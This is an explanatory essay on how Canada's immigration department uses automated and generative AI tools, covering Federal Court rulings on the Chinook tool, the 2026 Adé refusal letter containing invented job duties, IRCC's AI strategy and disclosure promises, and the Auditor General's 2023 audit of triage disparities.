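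In *Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), Federal Court Justice Andrew Little upheld the refusal of Ocran's study permit. Her uncle had about $25,000 in cash and $90,000 in a registered investment account, which is harder to draw on, while two years in Calgary would cost roughly $58,000. Little found that the officer had wrongly counted Ocran's lack of foreign travel against her and had not really explained why her study plan was unreasonable. He did not think either weakness was serious enough to overturn the refusal, since visa officers need not give extensive reasons.

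Although Ocran had not complained about Chinook, the minister asked Little to decide whether tribunal records were deficient because IRCC does not keep the spreadsheets that officers work from. The minister filed an affidavit to support the request, and Ocran objected to the affidavit. Little declined to rule because the two sides had no dispute about the record, the minister had not started a case of his own, and the court had no legal basis for giving advice. Little left the question for a case with a live dispute on the facts.

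Christian (2022) writes in *Canada Study Permit Litigation* that IRCC had wanted a test case to win judicial approval for Chinook. He knew of no other study permit case that had attracted so much attention from immigration lawyers. Wanting a test case suggests that the department already saw the missing spreadsheets as a legal risk.

More than a year passed before the next ruling on Chinook. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, attributes the delay partly to the government settling many of the challenges. A settlement may suit an applicant who mainly wants a new decision, but it sets no precedent for later applicants.

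### *Haghshenas* and *Raja*: the need for a link

Majid Haghshenas, the entrepreneur with the elevator business, raised the dispute over Chinook that *Ocran* had lacked. He argued that AI, in the form of Chinook, had produced his refusal, and that no decision made with the tool could be reasonable until IRCC explained how machine learning had replaced human input. But nobody explained to the judge how Chinook works, and the minister did not contest the claim about AI, according to Prehar.

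In March 2023, Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court accepted that AI had assembled the input to a visa decision, but held that this was irrelevant. An officer had made the decision, and the court's task was to examine that decision and the record. He wrote that overturning a refusal because of AI would "elevate process over substance".

This is a good answer to the claim that the refusal was unreasonable, but a weaker one to the claim that it was unfair, because procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. In *Baker*, the Supreme Court set aside a refusal for an appearance of bias without asking whether an unbiased officer would have reached the same result. Brown could have dismissed the fairness claim on the narrower ground that Haghshenas had not shown how using the software had denied him a fair process.

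IRCC welcomed the ruling but not its description of Chinook. In its 2024 briefing, IRCC complained that several judgments had linked the tool to AI despite the department's public statements to the contrary, and then cited *Haghshenas* as confirmation that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant. Karas and Asadi read the case more narrowly. They say a general objection to the software fails, but an applicant can still succeed by connecting the tool to a specific error, such as overlooked evidence.

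Justice Shirzad Ahmed took that approach two months later in the Federal Court's *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Afzal Raja had owned a Pakistani restaurant in Abadan, Iran, for 30 years and wanted a work permit to open one in Georgina, Ontario. The officer doubted his sales estimates and noted that he had no premises. Raja, who had the same lawyer as Haghshenas, argued that his application had not received a proper assessment because Chinook extracts data on many applications at once and generates notes in "a fraction of the time".

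Ahmed dismissed the case. Raja, a restaurant owner in Iran, was free to show how Chinook had made the process unfair for him, but he had offered no evidence that it had. Ahmed added that Chinook is not intended to assess evidence or decide applications, and that Raja had not shown otherwise. The ruling therefore put the burden on Raja to disprove the department's account of its own tool. Prehar reads it as an invitation to bring a challenge with better evidence.

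The officer made one factual mistake, writing that Raja was not a director of his own company when its articles of incorporation listed him as one. The mistake could have come from relying on a summary or from reading the articles in a hurry, and Raja had no way to find out which. Ahmed considered the error minor, because the officer had other grounds for the refusal and could not work out Raja's share of the company in any case.

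### Stock reasons in *Safarian* and *Khosravi*

Two applicants from Iran had more success in June 2023 by challenging what the officers had written. Justice Sébastien Grammond heard both cases in Vancouver and decided each within a day.

Farshid Safarian, a 32-year-old industrial engineer, wanted to study for an MBA, and his employer had promised him a higher position when he finished. The officer objected that his earlier studies were in another field, that he had held the same job for seven years and that the employer's letter did not mention a raise. In *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court observed that the officer's notes consisted largely of stock sentences that "appear to be generated by the Chinook software".

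The judge accepted the use of stock sentences, as he had in a 2019 ruling, provided the court can see that the officer considered the facts. But he found the rest of the reasoning "devoid of logic", since people often take an MBA after a degree in a different subject and some years of work. He set the refusal aside.

At the hearing, the minister's lawyer argued that the degree might change nothing, because the duties listed in the employer's letter matched Safarian's current duties almost word for word. This was a better reason than the officer's, but Grammond would not use it to support the refusal because the officer had not written it. This rule helps applicants who receive stock reasons, because the government cannot supply the missing explanation later.

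Some of the sentences in Safarian's file also appear in Ocran's. Both officers described the applicant as single, mobile, not well established and without dependents, and doubted that the studies would be "a reasonable expense". Ocran lost but Safarian won. Grammond explained that such results are possible because the evidence differs, so a sentence that is reasonable in one case may be unreasonable in another. Ocran's statements about her career plans were vague, while Safarian had a letter promising him a better job.

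Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work as a tour guide and planned to build a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. She applied for a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management at Niagara College. The officer refused her in three stock sentences, saying that she already had a higher degree, that the program looked redundant, and that it was not reasonable given its cost. Her husband's work permit application failed too.

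In *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond of the Federal Court used the applicant's study plan to answer each of the officer's points. She was changing careers, which explained why someone with an MBA would take a diploma. Guiding tourists is different from running a hotel. Once a program has benefits, how much to spend on it is largely the student's own choice. He thought the officer had taken a few facts and produced reasons "by ticking boxes", and that one more sentence might have been enough to explain the finding that the program was redundant.

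The notes recorded that IRCC had processed the application "with the assistance of Chinook 3+". Grammond wrote that he did not know whether the tool had caused the errors, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if such a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

Prehar calls *Safarian* the first win for an applicant challenging Chinook and credits the lawyer with arguing from the facts of the case. But Grammond found fault with the officer's reasoning and made no finding against the software, so the ruling doesn't help an applicant who received stock reasons that make sense. In a later case brought by a student, Rezvani Gilkolaei, the Federal Court confirmed that officers may ask what benefit a program would bring. It added that stock reasons may fall short if they overlook significant contrary evidence.

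### The evidence in *Mehrara*

Fatemah Mehrara's lawyer put together the fullest challenge to Chinook so far. Mehrara, 38, had studied chemical engineering in Iran and run a production business that stopped during the pandemic. Royal Roads University in British Columbia admitted her to a master's program in global management, and she planned to bring her son while her husband stayed in Iran. IRCC refused them both. The officer thought travelling with her son weakened Mehrara's ties to Iran, and did not see "a logical progression of studies and career". As in *Khosravi*, the notes recorded the use of Chinook 3+.

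Tao gave expert evidence for the applicants in a 1,105-page affidavit, of which 1,046 pages were exhibits. The minister asked Justice Battista to strike all of it, saying it was mostly argument and legal opinion. Battista agreed that this was true of many passages, but he admitted the affidavit because it helped him understand the technology, and gave the argumentative passages no weight. He also drew on an affidavit from Daponte. The officer who had refused Mehrara also swore an affidavit, and the applicants' side cross-examined her.

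They argued first that Chinook had fettered the officer, meaning it had kept her from using her own judgment. They noted that she had not produced Chinook's user manuals, that her affidavit closely resembled another officer's in a different case, and that by their calculation she had had very little time for the file. Battista called the argument speculative, reasoning that the lack of manuals had no bearing on whether she could decide independently, that a government lawyer might have supplied the wording of both affidavits, and that the calculation depended on untested assumptions that the minister disputed.

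The applicants also asked Battista to drop, in all cases involving Chinook, the legal presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. They argued that a tool that summarizes applications makes officers less likely to open the documents. Battista refused, writing that without the presumption, decision-makers would have to list and analyze every piece of evidence.

### Three requests for documents

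The applicants also argued that the tribunal record was incomplete. They wanted the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the Chinook spreadsheet. IRCC could not produce any of the spreadsheet material because it deletes everything the tool generates each day.

A party who wants more documents would normally ask the court to order production of relevant documents under Rule 17. The applicants had not done so because IRCC had kept nothing to produce. Battista held that this was still the proper route and that the gap in the record did not breach procedural fairness. Judges have overturned refusals when documents an applicant submitted were missing from the record, out of concern that the officer had never seen them. In this case, the officer had seen the material, but the judge could not.

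Battista then decided the point as if the applicants had asked for an order. He applied a 2023 Federal Court of Appeal ruling in a railway case, which held that a document's relevance depends on the real essence of the complaint in the notice that starts the case. Mehrara's notice alleged that the decision was unreasonable on the evidence and that she had received no reasons. The arguments about Chinook came later. Battista concluded that her main complaint was still a mismatch between her evidence and the officer's reasons, and that he needed only the evidence and the reasons to judge it.

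He gave further grounds for refusing each item:

- **Working notes.** These are passing thoughts from before the decision, and the officer's final notes replace them. They do not justify the decision, so they are not "reasons" of the kind that Baker won the right to see. Judicial review would become unworkable if judges had to examine everything an officer thought along the way.
- **Risk indicators.** The database entry was "N/A", so Mehrara's file had none. The officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were, and Battista concluded that they had played no part in her decision.
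- **The spreadsheet.** Everything in it was also in the case database, apart from the working notes. Battista found no evidence that it generated statistics of its own. Tao had sworn that he did not know whether officers still saw information on historical trends.

The finding on risk indicators is convincing for this file, but the officer's answer is a little troubling, because she did not know that the tool IRCC had given her had a warning function. Battista accepted that the applicants had raised legitimate concerns about data mining in the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. If that tool produced problematic categories and IRCC imported them into Chinook, bias could follow. But the applicants' own exhibits described a firewall and an anti-bias process between the two tools.

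His reasoning on the spreadsheet is less satisfying. If the database holds the same information, the spreadsheet adds no facts, but it could still show which facts the officer had in front of her and which she would have had to look up elsewhere. A judge would need to know this to test Grammond's worry about a truncated vision of an application. Mehrara did not need to prove it, but another applicant might need to.

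### Why the applicants still won

Battista set the refusals aside because the officer had not explained why a mother who travels with her son but leaves her husband behind has less incentive to return. He quoted an earlier ruling in which the court found that refusing a student because a child is coming along amounts to refusing everyone who brings a family member.

The officer had also doubted the logic of Mehrara's studies without addressing her study plan. Mehrara had explained that her old company had stopped operating, that she wanted to start a new workshop, and that she lacked the skills in supply chains, projects and finance that the program would teach. The officer had to say why she rejected this account. The officer also treated self-employment as inconsistent with studying, without explaining why.

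The case went back to IRCC for a different officer to decide. Nothing in the order prevents that officer from using Chinook.

Battista ended by warning that although the record was complete enough for this case, it might not be in others, particularly where an application carries risk indicators. For that reason, IRCC's systematic daily deletion of the tool's output "may not reflect best practice". He wrote that the principle that officials must justify their use of power would be hollow without a basic understanding of how they use it.

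IRCC says that not storing Chinook's data protects privacy because it avoids creating a new database of personal information. That is a reasonable concern about a central spreadsheet with millions of rows, but a weak reason not to save one row in the applicant's own file, which already contains almost all of the information. Battista raises a stronger objection, that officers' passing thoughts should not become material for litigation. IRCC could address this by saving the columns and risk indicators without the working notes.

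### Rulings since *Mehrara*

Judges have rejected challenges to Chinook in every known later ruling. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes two of them. In *Espinosa Cotacachi*, from late 2024, a woman who was refused an open work permit pointed out that her relatives had received very similar reasons and that the decision had come quickly. The judge found the similarity unsurprising because the family had relied on the same documents, and held that her concerns were speculation without "clear evidence".

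The judge in *Pjetracaj*, a 2025 visitor visa case, used the same phrase. Like Mehrara, the applicant argued that Chinook should displace the presumption that officers consider all the evidence, but could not show that the officer had used the tool. The line about Chinook 3+ in the notes therefore matters, although it shows only that the officer used the tool, not how.

The Federal Court dismissed the next challenge, *Dhaliwal v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, in July 2025. Manmohan Singh Dhaliwal had applied for a work permit to join his wife and daughter in Canada. An officer refused the application, partly because he lacked significant family ties outside Canada, and gave what Justice Angus Grant called "rather boilerplate reasons". Dhaliwal argued that Chinook had infringed his right to be heard, since the decision contained no analysis of his evidence.

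Grant held that a failure to consider evidence is a question of reasonableness rather than fairness, whatever technology the officer used. The officer also had not overlooked any evidence about Dhaliwal's father and sister in India. Dhaliwal told the court about them, but he had not mentioned them in his application and did not appear to have submitted the form that asks for close relatives.

*Kamyab*, a January 2026 ruling, concerned the same type of entrepreneur permit as *Haghshenas* and *Raja*. The court rejected claims of "mass refusal" and inadequate reasons, according to *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026). Yazdani represented the applicants in *Haghshenas* and *Raja*.

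None of these judges ordered IRCC to disclose how a tool had handled a file. Discussing *Mehrara* in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published on Administrative Law Matters, the legal scholar Paul Daly wrote that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all". He knew of no case in any Canadian court with the kind of evidence that would require more disclosure. Karas and Asadi reviewed the main Chinook rulings in July 2026 and described no disclosure order.

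Applicants have one other way to get documents. In 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal set out when a judge may order the production of documents that were not before the decision-maker. The party must allege misconduct in the process, known as maladministration, and offer believable evidence that gives the allegation an "air of reality", and the order must be proportionate. Canadian Lawyer describes how the Federal Court then applied this test outside immigration. An immigration applicant could try it too, but would first need some evidence about the software.

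### Proof that the department holds

The burden of proof is on the applicant, as it is in any judicial review, but most of the evidence about Chinook is held by IRCC or no longer exists. Karas calls this a "black box" problem because applicants must show how the technology affected their case, but the information they need is often unavailable. The test for relevance adds to the difficulty because applicants are more likely to get documents about the software if they complain about it at the outset, before they have seen the tribunal record.

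Access-to-information requests have produced general material on IRCC's systems, but the department withholds the keywords and indicators, saying that releasing them could encourage fraud. It also keeps no overall statistics on how officers use them, so an applicant who suspects that people with a certain indicator are almost always refused could not get the figures to check.

An article on Mondaq suggests that applicants may want to call AI experts and question the decision-maker. Mehrara's side did much the same, using Tao as its expert and cross-examining an officer, but Battista found no sufficient connection between Chinook and the error. Few people who are refused a study permit could pay for that much evidence.

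Battista wrote that applicants do not need to know what the software did, because the reasons show whether the officer considered the evidence. If an officer decides against important evidence without discussing it, the judge can infer that the officer overlooked it, and the burden of showing this "should not prove to be onerous". The applicants in *Safarian*, *Khosravi* and *Mehrara* won without proving anything about Chinook, and it did not matter whether the cause was a spreadsheet, haste or poor judgment.

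The reply works well when an applicant has filed detailed evidence and the officer has plainly ignored it. It works less well when the officer's reasons are short. Officers need not mention every document, so a judge often cannot tell whether the officer weighed an unmentioned document or never opened it, and the presumption then favours the officer. In *Ocran* the court let stand a conclusion that had no real explanation.

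Pre-written reasons weaken the reply further. Judges study an officer's reasons because they are supposed to express the officer's thinking. When the sentence comes from Module 4, a judge can't tell from the text whether the officer chose it after careful thought or because it was the closest one on the list. Officers used templates before Chinook, and a good template can express a real judgment, but even a sensible stock sentence is weaker evidence of thought than one the officer wrote for the applicant.

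The reasons in a single file also cannot reveal a problem that appears only across many files. If a risk indicator led officers to examine applicants from one region more closely, each refusal might be well reasoned even though the overall pattern was unfair. Applicants face the same difficulty with triage.

Some evidence may turn up in the files. Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive in October 2025 of a case in which the refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which raised doubts about whether anyone had reviewed it. Haghshenas and Raja lacked such concrete detail. The matching timestamps could also have an innocent explanation, such as the officer finishing the review and then entering everything at once.

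An applicant whose file shows a risk indicator probably has the best chance of a disclosure order, since Battista singled out those cases. That person could name the indicator in the first court filing and ask for everything connected with it. But an applicant refused abroad has 60 days to go to court, and IRCC deletes the spreadsheet on the day of the refusal.

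## The Adé refusal of 2026 and generative AI in refusal letters

Applicants who complained about Chinook had to guess what the software had done with their files. In late February 2026, however, Kémy Adé received a refusal letter in which IRCC acknowledged using generative AI to process her application. The department refused the application because of a job she had never held.

### A health scientist and a control-panel job

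Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from Sorbonne University and was working at McMaster University in Ontario as a post-doctoral research fellow and guest teacher. IRCC refused her permanent residence, saying her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. It listed those duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits", building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. She had included none of these duties in the application she filed about a year earlier.

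The Toronto Star broke the story on March 24, 2026, and later accounts rely on its report but differ on Adé's nationality. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) relays the Star's report at length. Its headline calls Adé Nigerian, but its text says she came from France. *When AI gets it wrong* (2026), by the Canadian lawyer Deidre Powell, also describes her as French. Her nationality does not affect the case, since IRCC refused her over her job.

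Applicants for economic immigration claim experience in a listed occupation, and an officer checks whether their job duties fit it. According to Moving2Canada, an immigration information site, the occupation code that IRCC cited was completely different from the one Adé had used. If so, the mismatch between a biomedical researcher's claim and a panel builder's duties would have been clear to anyone who compared them.

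IRCC put a disclaimer about AI at the bottom of the letter. According to *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot, the Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in an immigration refusal. IRCC stated in the disclaimer that, in the Star's words, "all generated content was verified by an officer", and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision.

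Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, could not understand how any human had reached that result. "I would love to see what the officer saw," he told the Star. He asked IRCC to reconsider, and the department reopened the file. It told the newspaper that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making process, which does not explain where the wiring duties came from.

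No known report gives the outcome of the reopened application, and no court is known to have ruled on the refusal. Reopening the file left little to litigate, because a win in court would normally have brought Adé only a new decision.

### How the wrong duties could have reached the letter

Vukelic concluded that the AI had "hallucinated", or made up, his client's job description. That is a natural inference because the letter mentions generative AI and contains an invented job, but nobody has published evidence of how the error happened.

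An officer may have used AI to summarize the application before deciding it. If the summary contained the wrong duties, the officer would have correctly found that those duties did not match the claimed occupation. IRCC's denial would then be true, because the officer made the decision and the tool recommended nothing, but it would not address the error in the summary that determined the result.

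Or the officer may have decided first and used AI only to write the letter. In that case the denial holds up better, but the letter Adé received cannot contain the real reason for the refusal, because the officer could not have relied on duties that a tool invented afterwards.

Alternatively, an officer or a tool may have taken the list from another applicant's file, since it reads like a real description of an industrial job. Generative AI might then have only tidied up a sentence, but IRCC would have sent Adé details of a stranger's work, which is a separate privacy problem.

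Whichever of these accounts is right, the officer's check failed. Comparing the letter with Adé's application for a minute would have shown that the duties were wrong. Whoever verified the text either did not compare it with her application or compared it with something else.

### What IRCC had told Parliament

On November 19, 2024, the government answered a written question from a member of Parliament about IRCC's use of AI. According to the answer, published on openparliament.ca, the department did not use "any external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT", to support decisions on applications. Staff could use ChatGPT and Copilot for personal productivity, such as drafting emails, translating and preparing presentations. However, IRCC had told them that entering personal information into external tools did not comply with the Privacy Act.

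The word "external" left room for the department's own tools, and according to the same answer, IRCC had already drafted internal guidance on generative AI in application processing. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a February 12 briefing that prepared the immigration minister for questions in the House of Commons, describes IRCC Assistant (Beta), an internal chatbot for writing, editing, summarization and analysis that the department launched in early 2026. Nobody has shown that an officer used it on Adé's file.

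In the briefing, IRCC stated that it does not allow generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". This denial is broader than the 2024 answer because it omits the word "external". In the next paragraph, IRCC listed "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies it was using. Adé's refusal followed about two weeks later.

The department can reconcile these statements by separating the processing of an application from the decision on it, as it did in Adé's letter. The separation makes sense for some work, such as using a chatbot to improve the wording of a request for a missing passport page. It makes less sense when an officer learns what an applicant does for a living from a generated summary, because the tool then supplies a fact on which the decision depends.

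The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2026) made a similar argument on February 26, around the time of Adé's refusal. He wrote that case summaries and refusal templates structure how information reaches officers, which goes far beyond passive assistance. The federal guidance on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making supports his point about summaries, since it covers software that gives an officer a summary.

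IRCC already discloses on its web page *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies* that it uses technology for "creating notes that summarize basic information for officers." It explained in the minister's briefing that these notes reduce the time officers spend searching the case database. The notes may not involve generative AI, but an error in them matters more when officers search the original file less.

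### What the AI strategy permits and bans

IRCC published its first AI strategy in February 2026, the month of Adé's refusal. It divides uses of AI into three groups. "Everyday" uses are administrative tasks that IRCC considers outside decision-making and rates low risk. "Program" uses carry a medium risk. They inform the people who run immigration programs, for example by finding anomalies, matching data or flagging simple files for a quick decision. The department will experiment with more ambitious systems but does not plan to adopt fully autonomous AI.

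IRCC's strategy lists creating summaries, producing documents and triaging applications as everyday tasks, although under the federal guidance triage can be one step in a decision. IRCC reasons that everyday tasks are simple and repetitive and pose "minimal risk to clients". One of its examples is a tool that summarizes access-to-information requests and suggests what to black out. The strategy does not distinguish between a bad summary there, which wastes an analyst's time, and a bad summary of an employer's letter, which can lead to someone being refused permanent residence.

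IRCC's tools may not refuse an application or recommend refusing one. Staff must keep personal information out of public AI tools, and the department will not use vision technology to profile, target or track people. It also promises to avoid deciding applications with "black box" models, whose logic nobody can explain, because applicants are entitled to a meaningful explanation.

These limits are IRCC's own policy. Section 186.1 of the immigration statute permits automated systems to make decisions, as the department pointed out in the minister's briefing. The strategy is a "living document" that IRCC expects to revise, and a future version could loosen the limits without any change in the law.

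Zeynab Ziaie, a Toronto immigration lawyer and co-founder of a group that monitors AI in immigration, told the Star that generative AI is itself a black box and that the same prompt could produce a refusal letter or an acceptance. IRCC can answer that it does not let the model choose the outcome. It could add that a summary is easier to check than a score, since a person can compare each line with the source document without knowing how the model works. I think this is the best argument for letting officers use generated summaries, but it holds only if they make the comparison.

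### What it promises to disclose

In its strategy, IRCC makes several promises that bear directly on Adé's letter. It will identify AI-generated output "as coming from a specific AI system" and rigorously validate all AI-generated information used in its administrative processes against reliable sources. It also accepts responsibility for "everything AI does" and promises to share failures openly.

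The promise to label AI-generated content was only partly kept in Adé's letter, because no published account of it names the system. Validation clearly failed, although IRCC could have checked the letter against her own application, which it had held for about a year. Failures were also supposed to be shared, but the public learned of this one from a newspaper.

IRCC also does not say who will see the label it promises to put on output. The promise appears in a passage on privacy and does not commit IRCC to putting a notice in every refusal letter that AI helped to write. Will Tao, who gave evidence in *Mehrara*, said in Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* that IRCC was "disclosing – or not disclosing" its use of generative AI in certain circumstances. As long as the practice is uneven, an applicant whose letter carries no notice cannot conclude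 that an officer wrote it without AI.

### Officer decision notes

Since July 29, 2025, IRCC has sent the officer's decision note with most temporary residence refusals, including those for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. It extended the practice to most permanent residence refusals on May 26, 2026. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) describes the note as the work of the officer who made the final decision and says that it explains the refusal.

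Applicants previously had to ask for these notes, and many did. Daily Hive's *Canada's immigration refusal letters will now explain why you're denied* cites a finding by the federal Information Commissioner that 78% of all federal access-to-information requests in 2022 to 2023 went to the immigration department. Sending the notes automatically saves applicants a wait that could outlast the deadline for going to court.

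Adé's refusal came three months too early for her to receive a note under the new practice. A note might have narrowed down when the false wiring duties first appeared. If the officer had recorded some other ground for refusal, that would have suggested that the duties were added only when someone drafted the letter. If the officer had recorded the duties, they must have appeared earlier. But the note would probably not have shown how they got there, because IRCC, in describing the notes, did not commit to recording the use of AI or attaching generated summaries. If an officer had copied a false line from a summary, the note would have looked like a mistaken reading of the file.

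IRCC may also remove portions of the notes to protect secure, private or other sensitive information. It does not send notes for electronic travel authorizations, temporary resident permits or humanitarian and compassionate applications. The last exclusion is striking because Mavis Baker used the officer's notes to win her humanitarian and compassionate case.

IRCC advises applicants not to treat the note as complete. It says those who go to the Federal Court should state that they have not received the reasons for the refusal, even if they have a note. The Court will then request the full reasons under Rule 9, and the applicant can find out whether anything is missing, a check that applicants who never go to court do not have.

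### The officer who verified the letter

IRCC's notice to Adé closely resembles the declaration a party must make at the IRB. Both disclose the use of AI and assure the reader that a person checked the result. But a party's declaration names that person, while IRCC's assurance, as the Star reported it, referred only to "an officer", so Vukelic had no particular person to ask what the officer saw.

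The department may have good reason to keep officers' names out of letters, since refused applicants are sometimes angry. A staff number would protect the officer and still let a supervisor or judge trace who approved the text. It would also lead officers to take the assurance more seriously when they give it.

Readers can check the two assurances in different ways. Anyone can look up a court ruling cited in a party's submission. The main source for Adé's letter was her own file, and she was best placed to see that the duties were false. An applicant would lose that advantage if the error were an omission. Suppose a summary left out the second of two employer letters, and the officer refused the applicant for having too little experience. The applicant would know that the conclusion was wrong, but not whether the software had dropped the letter, the officer had missed it, or the officer had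 read it and found it unconvincing.

### When the verification fails

The lawyer in *Hussein* paid $100 for relying on false AI output that he had neither checked nor declared. In Adé's case, the known consequence for IRCC was having to look at the file again. No rule sets a penalty for a department that wrongly assures an applicant that an officer has verified AI-generated text, and the responsibility accepted in the strategy comes with no consequence.

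Such a mistake mostly harms the applicant. Moving2Canada notes that applicants often have to find the error themselves, that they may lose income if they cannot work during the second review, and that even an admitted mistake does not guarantee approval. An applicant who had submitted the false duties would be in a far worse position, because IRCC could have suspected misrepresentation. IRCC told Alota that officers receive ongoing guidance on spotting irregularities in AI-generated documents. An officer who applied that guidance to Adé's refusal letter would not have sent it.

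There is a case against fining IRCC. The public would pay the fine, and a judge can already do what matters most to the applicant by overturning the refusal. A fine might also discourage IRCC from disclosing its use of AI. The notice in Adé's letter brought the department bad publicity that it might have avoided by leaving the notice out, much as a lawyer who declares AI use invites closer scrutiny. Requiring a notice in every letter that contains generated text would address that incentive better than a fine, because officials could no longer choose whether to disclose.

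If IRCC had declined to reopen the file, Adé would probably have had a strong case in the Federal Court. Powell notes that a judge can set aside a refusal based on facts that do not exist in the application. Adé would not have needed to prove that AI caused the mistake, just as nobody had to explain the false quotation in *Horvath*. She would still have had to meet the 15-day limit, because a request for reconsideration does not pause it.

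She would also have had a stronger case for obtaining documents than the applicants in the Chinook cases. The applicants in *Haghshenas* and *Raja* lost because they had not shown a link between the software and an error. Adé had the department's written acknowledgement that it had used generative AI, and an error of a kind that generative AI is known to make. She could have put both in her first court filing and asked for the generated text, the material the tool had worked from and any record of the officer's check.

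The government might have relied on Justice Battista's reasoning in *Mehrara* that working notes are passing thoughts which the final notes replace. That reasoning fits a generated summary poorly, because a working note records what an officer thought about the evidence, while a summary may be the only account of the evidence the officer read. No court is known to have decided whether such a summary belongs in the tribunal record, and Adé's case would not settle the question because IRCC decided to reopen her file.

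## The Auditor General's 2023 audit and gaps in the published assessments

Kémy Adé could tell that her refusal letter was wrong because she knew her own job. But an applicant can't tell from her own file that software sends most people from her country to a slower queue. That pattern appears only across many files, which Karen Hogan, the Auditor General of Canada, can examine. Her office audits federal departments and reports to Parliament. In October 2023 it published figures on how one of IRCC's automated tools had treated different nationalities.

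### What the auditors examined

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) covered eight permanent residence programs during 2022. These programs accounted for more than half of the permanent residence applications waiting at IRCC. The auditors used data from the department's case system and read a representative sample of 408 delayed files. They did not examine temporary residence, so they did not test the visitor visa triage system or Chinook.

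Many of the differences the auditors found had no evident connection with software. IRCC aims to process applications in the order they arrive, but in all eight programs it finalized newer applications ahead of older ones. The Dar es Salaam office had five times the workload of the Rome office with about as many staff. Among government-sponsored refugees, more than half of the applications from Somali and Congolese citizens were backlogged, compared with a third of those from Syrians.

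IRCC would have struggled to notice any of this because it did not track waiting times by citizenship. It had studied the gender of the people it admitted, but not whether gender, race or country affected how long they waited. It had promised in its anti-racism strategy to monitor for such differences by March 2024, but the auditors found that it had no plan for collecting the information it needed.

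### A faster queue for some couples

In April 2021 IRCC introduced an automated tool for people in Canada who apply for permanent residence through a spouse or partner. As in the visitor visa system, applicants who meet set criteria pass the eligibility stage automatically, and an officer makes every final decision. IRCC planned to spend some of the time it saved on the files that needed an officer, so that everyone would wait less.

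The auditors found that IRCC had done the required work before launch. It had assessed the tool's results as the Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires, obtained a peer review, analysed the effects on different groups and planned quality checks against officers' decisions. But sorting was expected to avoid putting anyone at a serious disadvantage only if IRCC moved enough staff to the manual files to keep the two groups' waits roughly equal. After launch, IRCC neither moved the staff nor monitored whether the tool was shortening waits for everyone.

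Couples whose applications the tool approved waited 7.7 months on average, while those whose applications an officer assessed waited 9.5. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's summary, IRCC had finalized 67% of the tool-approved applications and 51% of the officer-assessed ones. If the averages count only finalized applications, they probably understate the gap in waiting times, because nearly half of the officer-assessed applications were still open.

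Admission targets help to explain the difference. Officers finalize a fixed number of permanent residence applications each year. The department knew that, to meet its rising targets, it was finishing the automatically approved files quickly and leaving the manual ones behind. The fixed number weakens the argument that triage leaves nobody worse off, because a couple who move ahead take a place that a couple in the manual queue might have had that year. The auditors did not measure whether couples in the manual queue waited longer than they would have without the tool. The average processing time for family applications fell from 13 months in January 2022 to 10 in December, so some of those couples may have gained too.

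Waiting times also differed by nationality. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to an officer, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Indian and South Korean citizens received automatic approval at higher rates than others and waited less than average. The auditors accepted that files sent to officers may be more complex because of conditions in particular countries. Although these couples live in Canada, they may still need police certificates or other documents from their home countries. IRCC had not examined how much of the delay came from complexity, so it could not show that the difference was justified.

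### IRCC's reply

Hogan recommended that IRCC examine the differences in waiting time linked to its automated tools and reduce them as far as possible, including by assigning enough staff to the manual files. In a news release from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2023), she called on the department to "ensure that the tools it implements are not contributing to these differences".

IRCC agreed and said it would monitor waits in both groups, but that "full alignment is not expected or possible" because the files its tools do not approve tend to be more complex and need more documents and checks. It argued that the tools had made processing more efficient regardless of the applicant's country, and promised that, after further analysis, it would move staff to where they were needed.

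The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee considered the audit on December 5, 2023. IRCC's *Overview of the OAG Report Recommendations and IRCC Detailed Action Plan* (2023), prepared for that meeting, gives the deadlines. By January 2024, staff would create a regular report on waits in the two groups. By April 2024, they would draw up a plan to reduce any disparity that more staff could mitigate, and by April 2025, they would fully carry out any further steps.

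The plan uses a weaker test than the auditors did. The auditors compared the two groups with each other, while IRCC undertook to consider whether any differences fell "outside established Service Standards", the times within which it aims to decide. The program for couples in Canada had no formal standard in 2022, and IRCC used 12 months for its own reporting. An average wait of 9.5 months is within that limit, so the gap the auditors criticized might not have called for any action. Haitian couples waited far longer and might still have exceeded the 12-month limit.

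IRCC is not known to have published the results of this monitoring. By the end of 2022 it had begun using a similar tool for privately sponsored refugees, before it knew whether the first one was shortening waits for everyone. In May 2024 it launched two more for spouses and partners who apply from abroad.

### Reviews since 2023

The Auditor General has reported on IRCC once since then, in a March 23, 2026 report on reforms to the International Student Program. She found "critical weaknesses" in the department's controls against misuse of student visas, according to *IRCC acting on auditor recommendations* (2026), a Canadian Press story carried by Narcity. At a parliamentary committee in April, IRCC's deputy minister said that budget limits should not determine how many flagged students the department investigates. The discussion was about people who should not have received or kept a permit.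 No published audit is known to have examined whether software treats honest visitor visa applicants fairly, although IRCC's use of advanced analytics began with visitor visas.

IRCC says it received a perfect score on the questions about compliance with the Directive in the Management Accountability Framework, the Treasury Board's assessment of how well government departments are run. IRCC did not say what the questions were.

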